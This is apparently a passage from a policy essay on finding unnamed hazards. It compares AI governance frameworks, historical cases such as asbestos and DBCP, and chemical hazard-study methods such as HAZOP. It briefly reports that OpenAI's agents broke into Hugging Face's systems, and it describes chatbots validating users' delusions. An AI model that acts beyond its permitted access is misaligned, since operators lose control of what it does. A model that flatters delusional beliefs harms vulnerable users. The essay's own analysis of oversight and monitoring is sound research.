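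Measure 3.2 calls for open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This testing belongs to the sixth step, in which the developer analyses risks it has already identified, and its stated purpose is to improve understanding of "the systemic risk". A tester assessing the risk of biological weapons may discover an unexpected way in which the model helps to make them, but nobody has to test the model for a kind of harm that is missing from the list.

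A curious tester may still find an unnamed hazard by accident. The developer must consider relevant information about its model when it compiles candidate risks, so an odd result from one round should inform the next. How often that happens depends on whether testers report findings unrelated to their assignments.

Under Measure 4.1, a developer must define measurable levels for each of the four specified risks, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. For a risk that it finds itself, it can use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This makes sense, since nobody may know how to measure a new hazard. But a company that identifies a fifth risk still has to develop scenarios, run tests and make estimates that a competitor avoids by searching less thoroughly. The Code does little to offset this incentive to search less, beyond requiring a structured search and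 a report to the AI Office.

The experts who led the drafting saw a similar gap at the regulator. In their statement on the final text, they warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. Like work on a named risk, an open search needs a budget and someone responsible for it. The experts asked for a unit to do this scanning, and for the Code to be reviewed regularly, for example every two years.

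### Other ways to combine them

Article 9 of the AI Act covers a different group of products, the "high-risk" systems that organisations use for purposes such as recruitment or exam marking. The Act lists these uses, much like the OECD's box, but Article 9 contains no list of hazards. Providers must identify "known and the reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider foreseeable misuse. They must then evaluate other risks that monitoring reveals once the system is on the market. Article 9 therefore does not require providers to address a hazard that nobody could have foreseen until monitoring reveals it.

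The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts the open search and the list in separate documents, both voluntary. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST asks organisations to have the staff, methods and records to identify and track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent" risks. It also asks them to have procedures for responding when they find a previously unknown risk. Few other frameworks cover what should happen after a discovery. But a company could meet NIST's request with either a quarterly meeting or a permanent research team.

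NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) then names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for them. Because the list is a separate document, NIST can revise it without changing the framework. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Profile treats human behaviour and people's interactions with AI as critical sources of risk, and that many companies' frameworks neglect these sources. One of the Profile's entries mentions emotional entanglement with an AI system, and the makers of the language tutor would have learned more from that entry than from their own questionnaire.

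Campos and colleagues go further than the EU Code by putting open-ended testing in the identification stage. A developer would first collect known risks from published classifications, then commission open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm without confining themselves to set categories. Both staff and outsiders would take part, with enough time, expertise and access to the model, and the developer would promise not to suppress the outsiders' findings. Several rounds of review would follow, each more thorough than the last. A new and severe risk would then be named and given the same full analysis as known risks, and the developer could make someone responsible for it and test for it.

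Even here, the main example is a new route to a familiar harm. Developers had worried that a model might help make biological weapons with knowledge from its training. Once models could read very long documents, a user could supply the missing knowledge instead. Finding this route was useful because a test of what the model remembers would miss it, but biological weapons were already on every list. Adding testers also will not give red teaming enough time to observe slow harms, since it may last weeks before release and Maria's isolation took eight months.

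### What companies have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, against 65 criteria. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, 25 for limited information, and so on up to 100. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 for Anthropic, with a median of 18.

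All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent on identifying unknown risks. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". No company committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. The companies said more about known risks, and OpenAI scored 63 per cent for its coverage of them.

The study also calculates that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other, but this will not work for unknown risks, because the best practice available to copy scores 10 per cent.

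These figures measure written commitments, not practice. Stelling and colleagues left out research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but the researchers doubted whether such work should count if the current framework does not mention it. A company that searches thoroughly but writes little about it will therefore score badly. Companies can also fall short of what they write, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the usual report after committing to share test results. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI is not neutral, because it based the criteria on its own proposal and helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

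Still, strict marking alone probably doesn't explain a near-zero score across twelve companies. The narrower conclusion is that in 2025 none of these companies had made a firm public promise to look for unnamed hazards, so outsiders had no such promise to hold them to.

The SaferAI scores predate Anthropic's separate compliance framework, issued in December 2025, and the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in February 2026. Anthropic uses the compliance framework to meet SB 53 and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. OpenAI also has two documents. If a company puts its legal duties in one document and its wider ambitions in the other, a promise to search for unknown risks will probably end up in the one that is harder to enforce.

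OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code, shows what a combined design can produce. OpenAI describes a broad process for identifying systemic risks, using its own research and advice from outside experts, and arrives at exactly the four that the Code specifies. OpenAI may have considered and rejected others for good reasons, but the published document does not list any. This is only one example, but it fits the worry that companies will treat a compulsory minimum as the whole list.

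The same document shows that naming a risk can help even when it has not produced a test. OpenAI sets out three levels of danger for hacking, for weapons and for loss of control. It sets out none for harmful manipulation, calls its approach there "exploratory", and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. But because the document names manipulation, a regulator can see that the levels are missing and ask about them, which would not be possible with an unnamed hazard.

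OpenAI has made more changes since the break-in at Hugging Face. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers set out a structured, evidence-based safety argument before continuing an advanced training run, and includes guidelines for investigating incidents of model misbehavior. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

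Broad monitoring gives OpenAI more chances to record a signal of a new hazard, but people may not recognise it. The automated part of the system raises an alert for "concerning" activity, and somebody has to decide in advance what counts as concerning. Investigating incidents is more promising, because an investigator starts from something strange that happened and doesn't have to categorise it first.

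OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, describes an arrangement for four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside, including through discussions with employees. Assessors who only check whether existing safeguards work are unlikely to find a hazard that nobody has named. They have a better chance if they can also ask staff what has puzzled them lately and follow up on the answers.

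## The case that outsiders and experience find new hazards

An open procedure and a compulsory list both leave most of the search for hazards to the company that makes the product. Some researchers doubt that companies will ever search well. They expect injured workers, doctors, inspectors, journalists and independent scientists to name most new hazards, and would rather protect these people's chances to be heard than add another step to an internal procedure. Three older arguments about the limits of foresight support this view, although the people who made them disagreed about what to do.

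### Why foresight fails

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma, which Genus and Stirling quote in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that early study helps little because many effects become evident only once people use the technology widely and it becomes part of social and economic life.

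Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions easy to reverse. He advised societies to keep several technologies available, prefer many small units to a few huge ones, and continue looking for errors. By this standard, a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers is fairly safe because the developer can change it in a day, while a model that anyone can download is much harder to take back.

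Perrow, an American organisational theorist, drew a gloomier conclusion from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) argues that some systems are bound to have accidents that no designer could anticipate. The parts of these systems affect one another in ways that are hard to see, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. The systems are also "tightly coupled", meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Nobody could check every combination in advance, because a plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 41 billion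 possible sets of four.

Perrow's own account poses a problem for this argument. Michelson, an engineer at a power company that was considering buying a similar reactor, had described the course of the accident in a memo with remarkable accuracy. The nuclear regulator received the memo in November 1977, 16 months before the accident, and the reactor's manufacturer received it the following April. Perrow argues that warnings like this stand out only afterwards, because the regulator was getting about 2,000 event reports a year. That may well be why nobody acted, but it doesn't show that the accident was unforeseeable, since an outsider with a reason to look had foreseen it. The encyclopedia entry also classes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable, so several of the best-known accidents were not of the unforeseeable kind.

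The political scientist Wildavsky (1979) was more optimistic about accidents in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine American Scientist written days after Three Mile Island. He argued that if people may try only what is guaranteed not to go wrong, they can try nothing new and will have no errors to learn from. He contrasted anticipation with resilience, "the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur". Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation requires people to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. People know none of this about an unnamed hazard. Resilience needs only general resources, such as money, knowledge and organisation, that people can apply to whatever problem comes up.

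Wildavsky would have used anticipation to guard against the most likely and most dangerous harms, and relied on resilience for the rest. But trial and error works well only if errors show up soon, do limited damage and have clear causes.

Perrow thought that society should abandon or redesign the most dangerous systems, while Wildavsky wanted people to go on experimenting. Their arguments and Collingridge's show that prediction is hard for everyone, but they don't show that outsiders are better than companies at finding hazards. The best-known source of evidence about who finds them is *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories that the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013.

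### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. A year later Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said that ten people had been working in the room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos*, their chapter of the 2001 volume, that nobody checked the man's claim. In his evidence to a government inquiry in 1906, Murray added that factories were now taking considerable care over dust, and the inquiry did not include asbestos disease among the industrial diseases it recognised.

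By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The British government's first health study of asbestos workers did not appear until 1930, when it found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, thirty-three years after Deane's report, but the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. Britain adopted a complete ban on asbestos in 1998.

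The cancers were a separate discovery. Turner Brothers, a large manufacturer, looked three times for lung cancer among its Rochdale workers and found no evidence of it, but the company doctor admitted to knowing no statistics. In 1953 the company asked an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to study the question. He found that workers with 20 or more years of exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the directors tried to suppress the result. In South Africa, a local doctor, Sleggs, noticed several cases of mesothelioma, a very rare cancer, near the asbestos mines. Sleggs and a pathologist, Wagner, talked to the patients' families and colleagues and found past exposure to asbestos in 45 of 47 cases. For some patients, the only exposure was playing on waste heaps as children.

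The record therefore fits the outsider view fairly well on who notices hazards. Gee and Greenberg conclude that authorities should take victims, lay people and "competent observers" such as inspectors and family doctors seriously, because they can be years ahead of the experts. But better protection for the channel Deane used to report hazards would not have changed much, because her fellow women inspectors repeated the warning in 1909 and 1910 in annual reports that circulated widely among politicians and policy-makers, who ignored it. The state also paid Deane to go into factories and report whatever she found, so she was not an outsider in the way an injured worker is. Her inspections were a risk-agnostic process run by someone other than the company.

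Trial and error also works badly for asbestos because the diseases take between 10 and 40 years to appear, and factories usually get cleaner in that time. Whenever there was evidence of harm, someone could say that it reflected older, dirtier conditions, and it would take another 20 years or more to prove otherwise. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". By 1965, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that a Dutch ban that year, instead of in 1993, would have spared some 34,000 victims.

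Nobody in 1898 could have named mesothelioma as a risk of asbestos, but strict control of the dust, which Deane had already seen was a hazard, would still have prevented many cases.

### A pesticide whose makers knew first

DBCP, a pesticide used to kill soil worms on pineapple and banana plantations, counts partly against the outsider view, because its manufacturers found the hazard first. By 1958 Shell and Dow both had results from tests on rats. Shell's contractor, Charles Hine, found that males' testes shrank at 5 parts per million in the air, and that all the males were sterile at 20 parts per million. Bingham and Monforton write in *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility* (2013) that Hine joked at a party around 1960 about having discovered a male contraceptive. He and his colleagues published their data in 1961 and recommended keeping workers' exposure below 1 part per million.

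US regulators approved the pesticide the same year. The label did not mention testicles, and nobody monitored the health of the people who made or sprayed it. Shell argued that the smell would give workers adequate warning, but they could smell the chemical only at 1.7 parts per million, which was already above the recommended limit.

In 1977 several men at a California factory that made the pesticide DBCP told one another over lunch that they were worried about not having children. Their union arranged sperm counts for seven of them, and all were zero or close to it. That July the union contacted Bingham, who then ran workplace safety at the US Department of Labor. Government researchers went to the factory and found that nine of 13 production workers had no sperm and the other four had very little, although the air contained less than half the recommended maximum of DBCP. The union formally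 asked for exposure limits on 23 August, and Bingham's agency issued emergency limits on 9 September. Sprayers in Latin America and elsewhere went on using DBCP, and by the 1990s tens of thousands of plantation workers were said to have suffered from it.

The companies' animal tests revealed the hazard 19 years before the workers discovered it. In terms of the four stages, the makers recorded the signal, recognised it and told the regulators, but then almost nothing happened. The makers also skipped the monitoring that any version of the due diligence cycle requires. A few dozen sperm counts in the 1960s would probably have shown that the limit was too high. The workers' discovery mattered because it forced the government to act and showed that men were being harmed at levels the experts had considered safe.

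### The 88 alleged false alarms

In every case in the 2001 volume, the warning proved right. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* says that the editors chose 14 well-known hazards whose effects people now understand, and that most of the authors had taken an active part in the events. Greenberg, for instance, had helped set up the first register of asbestos mesothelioma. Histories selected this way can show who first warned of a real hazard, but not how many inspectors and doctors warned about something harmless.

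The editors had invited industry representatives to supply examples of needless precaution but judged none of the examples suitable. To fill the gap, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and scientists could later say with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

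Only four of the 88 passed. About a third of the others turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and the science on another third was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where the critics had looked at only one of several risks.

The American swine flu programme did the most human harm of the four. In 1976 twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. Government scientists feared a repeat of 1918 and recommended vaccinating the whole population. About 40 million people had the injection, but the epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, which is what Collingridge would have recommended. The advisory committee never properly discussed this option. The alarm came from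 official experts, not from victims or campaigners.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their 88 cases are ones that critics of regulation complained about. Four out of 88 therefore measures the critics' accuracy more than the warnings', and is not a false-alarm rate. The standard for declaring a suspected hazard harmless is also very high. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, the count of false alarms would rise from four to more than 30.

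An opinion piece published by Cambridge Network objects that the definition excludes any scare on which regulators did not act. In 1998 a small study of 12 children in The Lancet suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, based partly on what parents remembered. Large studies found no link, and most of the authors later withdrew their support for the claim, but in the meantime fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner leave this case out of the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The exclusion matters a good deal for the outsider view because the warning came from parents and a clinician, through a journal and the newspapers, which are the channels that supporters of that view want to strengthen.

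A fairer test would take every warning that inspectors and doctors gave in some past year and check whether each one proved right. Deane's report for 1898 covered four dusty trades, and it would be useful to know whether the warnings about the other three were also right.

### Delusions and chatbots

Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, began trying out chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes his "gut feeling" that they could be risky for people prone to delusions. He raised this risk in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, arguing that the conversation feels so real that users easily get the impression that they are talking to a person, and that the mystery of how the system works leaves plenty of room for paranoid explanations.

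Østergaard had no patients to report. *Chatbots and delusions*, a later journal article, says the concern was then "merely based on speculation". By the summer of 2025, a series of real cases and extensive press coverage had made the editorial look "uncomfortably prescient", as Dolan (2025) puts it in *ChatGPT psychosis*. Østergaard returned to the subject that July in a paper subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". Journalists therefore did not name this hazard, though they probably did more than the editorial to make companies notice it.

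Measurement came later, when OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. That was over half a million of its more than 800 million weekly users, including people who would have been ill anyway. Psychiatrists at Aarhus searched the health records of around 54,000 patients (the figure given in The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*) for mentions of chatbots, and found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. This method misses patients who never mentioned a chatbot or whose doctor did not write it down, and it cannot prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause such harm, but calls his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until somebody has tested it. Hudon and Stip (2025) likewise use "AI psychosis"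 as a description, not a diagnosis.

Developers already knew part of this hazard. Researchers at Anthropic reported in December 2022 that language models tend to repeat users' own opinions back to them, and a model that agrees with everything is an obvious danger to someone who is losing touch with reality. Østergaard, a psychiatrist, made the link to psychosis, but a developer may have made it earlier. Aarhus University describes him as "among the first" to see the risk, and people outside the companies do not know what unpublished assessments contained in 2023. Evidence of a hazard can stay inside a company for years, as Shell's rat data did for about three.

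Any of the companies could have learned of the hazard after August 2023. A developer that paid one psychiatrist to read the journals and talk to its chatbot for a week could have recorded it almost two years before newspapers reported it. Developers can also test for it without patients. PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* reports on a study in JAMA Psychiatry which found that chatbots tend to validate delusional statements rather than offer help. A company could run a similar test before release once someone had told it what to look for.

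### What outsiders can see, and who has to listen

Defenders of internal procedures point out that outsiders usually find a hazard only after somebody gets hurt. Deane, Sleggs and the men in California all started from injuries. Waiting for injuries may be tolerable when the first ones are few and treatable, but it is a poor plan for a hazard that stays hidden for 40 years or kills thousands of people the first time. Michelson and Østergaard are the exceptions. Both had expert knowledge and could examine the technology itself. Michelson examined a reactor that his employer might buy, and Østergaard examined a chatbot that anybody could use.

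Outsiders rarely get such a chance with what happens inside a laboratory. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but only after they had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Outsiders can sometimes find other evidence. When the American doctor Irving Selikoff could not get an asbestos company's records, he used a trade union's instead and found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure. But his study depended on the union's good records and on two decades of exposure. Outsiders have no equivalent for a model that a developer has so far used only internally.

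Defenders can also say that due diligence already includes listening to outsiders. It is part of the OECD's second step, and drug regulators have routinely collected doctors' reports since thalidomide. This reply is fair and removes much of the supposed conflict between the two approaches, because a company that follows the OECD's advice properly will hear from people like the California workers.

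But the company then decides what to do with what it hears. Turner Brothers invited Doll in and then tried to suppress his findings. Even the workers' own side could dismiss a warning. In 1932 a freelance investigator, Reginald Tage, told Britain's Trades Union Congress about three asbestosis cases complicated by cancer. Its medical adviser, Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, suggested paying him a small fee to get rid of him. Yet in a 1934 book, Legge wrote that opportunities to discover and prevent asbestos disease had been "badly missed". Slides on the second *Late lessons* volume from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) include the line "Early warners need protection". Tage's experience shows why a company's own complaints procedure cannot be the only route for warnings.

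Protecting outsiders would, by itself, also have helped the people who started the vaccine scare. Neither their warning nor Østergaard's looked especially solid when it appeared, and it was later research that distinguished them. A rule that protects outsiders therefore also needs to give somebody the duty to investigate what they report, the money to do it, and access to the company's records. The union in California had federal researchers who could test the air and the men within weeks. Deane asked for reliable statistics on deaths in the dusty trades, but the government took more than 30 years to produce a health study of asbestos workers.

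## What hazard studies found and missed before a technology was used

Chemical engineers have spent more than half a century trying to find hazards on paper, before a plant starts up or anyone gets hurt. Their main method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which turned 50 in 2018 (Crawley, 2018, *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*). *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013) calls it probably the most widely used way of identifying hazards in the process industries. A HAZOP team works from guidewords instead of a list of hazards, so its record is the longest available trial of the kind of search the OECD recommends.

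### Guidewords on one reactor

T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a single 2,450-gallon reactor. A HAZOP team would begin by choosing a "node", a section of the plant small enough to discuss in detail. Here the node is the reactor during the first step of each batch.

Next the team writes down how the designers intended the node to work. An operator heats the mixture, and the blocks of sodium metal in it melt at about 99°C. At 149°C he turns off the heating, because the reaction now makes its own heat, and at 182°C he starts running water through a jacket around the reactor to cool it. The team then picks a parameter, such as temperature or cooling water flow, and puts a guideword, such as "more", in front of it. The deviation "more temperature" means the reactor is hotter than the designers intended. For each deviation the team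 asks what could cause it, what would follow, and what safeguards exist.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB (2009), an agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate, described the reactor in enough detail to fill in part of such a study:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard at T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sodium | Workers load too many blocks | Faster reaction | One pallet of four drums per batch |
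| No cooling water | Supply valve fails closed, or a pipe blocks | Temperature keeps rising past 182°C | No backup supply ready for immediate use |
| Less cooling | Drain valve sticks open, or minerals build up in the jacket | The same, perhaps more slowly | Repairs after a failure, but no preventive maintenance |
| More temperature | Any loss of cooling, or a faulty reading | Unknown above 193°C | The cooling system that has just failed |
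| More pressure | The reaction makes gas faster than the vent removes it | The reactor bursts | A disk that gives way at 400 pounds per square inch, sized for normal running |

The most useful entry in a hazard study is "unknown". The chemist at T2 Laboratories had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, and none had gone above 193°C. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) searched the literature and found nothing on how dangerously this process could react. A team that took the gap seriously would have asked for a test at higher temperatures. When the CSB commissioned one after the accident, a second and more violent reaction began at about 199°C, six degrees above the hottest test T2 had run. It raised the pressure by 32,000 pounds per square inch per minute and burst the test cells.

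On 19 December 2007, the cooling failed during T2's 175th batch and the reactor exploded, killing four people, injuring 32 and releasing as much energy as 1,400 pounds of TNT. A design consultant had advised T2 to do a HAZOP, but the CSB found no evidence that it ever did. The CSB thinks a thorough one would probably have shown that T2 needed to test the reaction. The remedy might have been cheap, because the mixture would probably have boiled off before the second reaction started if the relief disk had been set to burst at 75 pounds per square inch instead of 400.

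T2 is a very strong example for supporters of an open process. Apparently nobody had described the hazard in T2's process, and the company used none of the chemicals on the workplace regulator's list, yet two ordinary words would have led a team to it. A team that missed the hazard once would also have had another chance to find it, since "no cooling water", "less cooling" and "more temperature" all lead to the same explosion. But the guidewords contain no chemistry, so they would only have given T2 a reason to run the test that would have found the hazard. The example is also hypothetical. T2's owners had never worked with reactive processes and might have written "temperature rises, operator adds water" and moved on.

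### "Not Applicable"

Morton International made a yellow dye for fuel in Paterson, New Jersey. In January 1995 a team there studied the hazards using the "What if?" method, which is less structured than HAZOP and has members ask what might go wrong. One of the written questions was "What if runaway reaction occurs?", and the team recorded the hazard and its consequences as "Not Applicable". Three years later a runaway reaction blew the hatch off the reactor, sent a fireball through the roof and injured nine workers.

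CSB's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident* attributes the hazard study's oversight to missing information. In 1987, tests arranged by Morton's researchers in England showed that the dye breaks down above about 220°C and gives off a great deal of heat. In April 1989, the researchers faxed Paterson a review recommending further tests and emergency equipment. The information package that the study team used six years later left all this out. It did include notes from a pilot plant, where staff had found that they could control the reaction by heating the mixture in stages. The team also did not consider four production batches that had already overheated. According to CSB's *Morton International Explosion*, operators had recorded temperature problems in eight of 32 batches by the time of the explosion.

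The team at Paterson had already asked the right question, so better guidewords would not have helped. It needed a document that was in the company's own files. Crawley writes that HAZOP is limited only by its users' imagination and creativity, but Morton's team was also limited by the documents it had. *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA*, a note from the safety consultancy Primatech, states that all such methods depend on a team's brainstorming and subjective judgement of which events are credible.

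### When parts fail and when they work

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes one component at a time, asks how it could fail, and traces the effect on the next level of the system. At Morton, an analyst might start with a steam valve that sticks open, overheats the reactor, and causes a runaway reaction. A HAZOP team could find the same accident by starting from "more temperature" and working back to the valve. FMEA suits machines with many well-understood parts, and aircraft makers use it widely. It is weaker at finding new hazards because the analyst has to know how each part can fail.

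A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines how each part of a system could fail, so it can miss accidents in which no part fails. In June 1999, a truck driver arrived on the night shift at Whitehall Leather in Michigan with a load of sodium hydrosulfide. The shift supervisor had only ever received "pickle acid" on that shift, assumed this was more of it, and sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The two chemicals reacted to produce hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver. An FMEA of the tank would have identified possible failures such as leaks and broken gauges, but the tank was working properly.

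Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, for accidents like this one. The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the process, and examines every command. A command can be dangerous if it is not given, is given in the wrong circumstances, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon or goes on too long. "Unload into that tank" was a normal command given in the wrong circumstances. The analyst then asks why a sensible supervisor would give it, and finds that he judged what was in the truck by what earlier trucks had carried. STPA starts with a set of harms and prompts, much as the OECD does, and leaves the analyst to work out the causes.

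A good HAZOP team might have identified the same accident through the guideword "other than", as in "a liquid other than pickle acid". The methods overlap, and their users disagree about how much. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They argue that neither HAZOP nor FMEA is guaranteed to find every hazard, and that only an approach that treats the plant and its people as one system can do so. Their claim about HAZOP and FMEA is well supported, but their claim about the systems approach is harder to accept, since nobody can show that any method has found everything.

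### How much the methods miss

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, tried to measure how many of the factors contributing to incidents could be identified by HAZOP, FMEA, a method for analysing human errors and a method for analysing management failures. They collected descriptions of 51 accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants, and added 18 from an accident databank. For each contributing factor, they judged whether a plant-wide analysis with each method would have identified it.

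The overall score was 0.55, so the methods would have missed nearly half of the contributing factors. They scored 0.66 on physical equipment, 0.49 on human actions, and only 0.33 on management and the flow of information, which includes failures like Morton's missing fax. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the plant's state were the hardest to identify. Later studies that check hazard analyses against incidents have also commonly found that the analyses identify only about half of the important scenarios.

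These figures rest on judgements about hypothetical studies. The judges knew what had gone wrong, which makes it easy to believe that a team would have thought of it, so the true scores may be lower. They could also be higher if the plants had already fixed the hazards that were easiest to find, because the remaining incidents would then be unusually hard to foresee. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, avoided some of these problems by studying a risk analysis procedure in practice while a chemical plant was under construction and then in operation. Taylor also set a more modest standard for completeness: analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not yet investigated. Morton's team would not have met even this standard, because it wrote "Not Applicable" beside a question that it had not investigated.

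Consultants who run HAZOPs are more confident. Process Improvement Institute, an American firm that has led thousands of them, says that a team with an experienced leader, expert members, up-to-date drawings and a good understanding of the process will find most accident scenarios and nearly all the major ones. It says that when its studies have missed something, it was usually because the client refused to pay attention to phases such as startup. These claims are hard to test because, after any accident that a HAZOP missed, someone can point to a condition that the client did not meet.

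The firm is more persuasive about what teams fail to examine. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (Tew and Bridges, 2017), written by two of its staff, estimates that most hazard analyses address less than 10 per cent of the hazards that arise when a plant is starting up, shutting down or being maintained while it runs. The firm has an interest in selling longer studies, but accidents of this kind do happen. In March 2001, workers at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, abandoned a startup and diverted the hot plastic into a waste tank. A layer several inches thick hardened against the wall and blocked every vent, while the molten core kept breaking down and producing gas. The tank burst as workers tried to open its cover, killing three people. A team that had examined only normal running would have had little reason to consider how plastic might behave in a waste tank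 after a failed start.

Primatech warns that dividing a plant into nodes can also lead teams to overlook scenarios, because they concentrate on individual nodes. It recommends adding "global" nodes that cover the whole process, so that somebody asks about floods or a power cut that would affect everything at once.

These studies mostly count familiar problems such as faulty valves, mistakes and poor maintenance. None of them measures how well teams find hazards that were new to everyone. The same teams would probably do no better with hazards they had never seen than with familiar ones.

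### Lists against procedure: 167 chemical accidents

After a toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American regulators combined a list with an open procedure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, issued its rule in 1992. A plant with enough of a listed chemical, or a large quantity of flammable material, must analyse the hazards of its process, but the rule does not say which hazards to examine. The list works rather like the OECD's screening questionnaire, and the analysis that follows is largely risk-agnostic.

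The CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) tested this arrangement on one type of accident, the uncontrolled chemical reaction. The CSB searched more than 40 sources and found 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, which killed 108 people. Half of the incidents involved chemicals that OSHA's rule did not cover, and 30 per cent involved chemicals that it did. The CSB could not tell for the other 20 per cent. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule missed about 60 per cent of the incidents, because the agency had found no workable way to define a reactive chemical and had listed none for reactivity.

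OSHA's list named 131 chemicals, only 38 of them for being highly reactive. OSHA took those 38 from a 1975 edition of a guide for firefighters and did not update the list when the guide's ratings later changed. The unions wanted OSHA to add every chemical that the guide rated as even slightly unstable, but the CSB calculated that this would have covered less than half of the chemicals in the 167 incidents.

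The main problem was that the guide rated each substance on its own. Thirty-six per cent of the incidents happened because two incompatible chemicals came into contact, as at Whitehall Leather, where neither chemical was on the list. More than 200,000 chemicals appear in national and international regulations, and they make about 20 billion possible pairs, even without accounting for temperature, quantity or impurities. The CSB concluded that using lists of chemicals is "an inadequate approach for regulatory coverage of reactive hazards".

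The open procedure also did poorly. The CSB had information on causes for only 37 of the incidents. Companies had failed to identify the hazard properly in nine of these and had evaluated it badly in 16, together more than 60 per cent of the 37. Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania knew that its product, hydroxylamine, could explode, and the substance was on OSHA's list. In February 1999 the company was distilling its first full-scale batch when the solution reached a concentration of 86 per cent, about the level at which hydroxylamine can detonate. The explosion killed five people, including an employee of the business next door.

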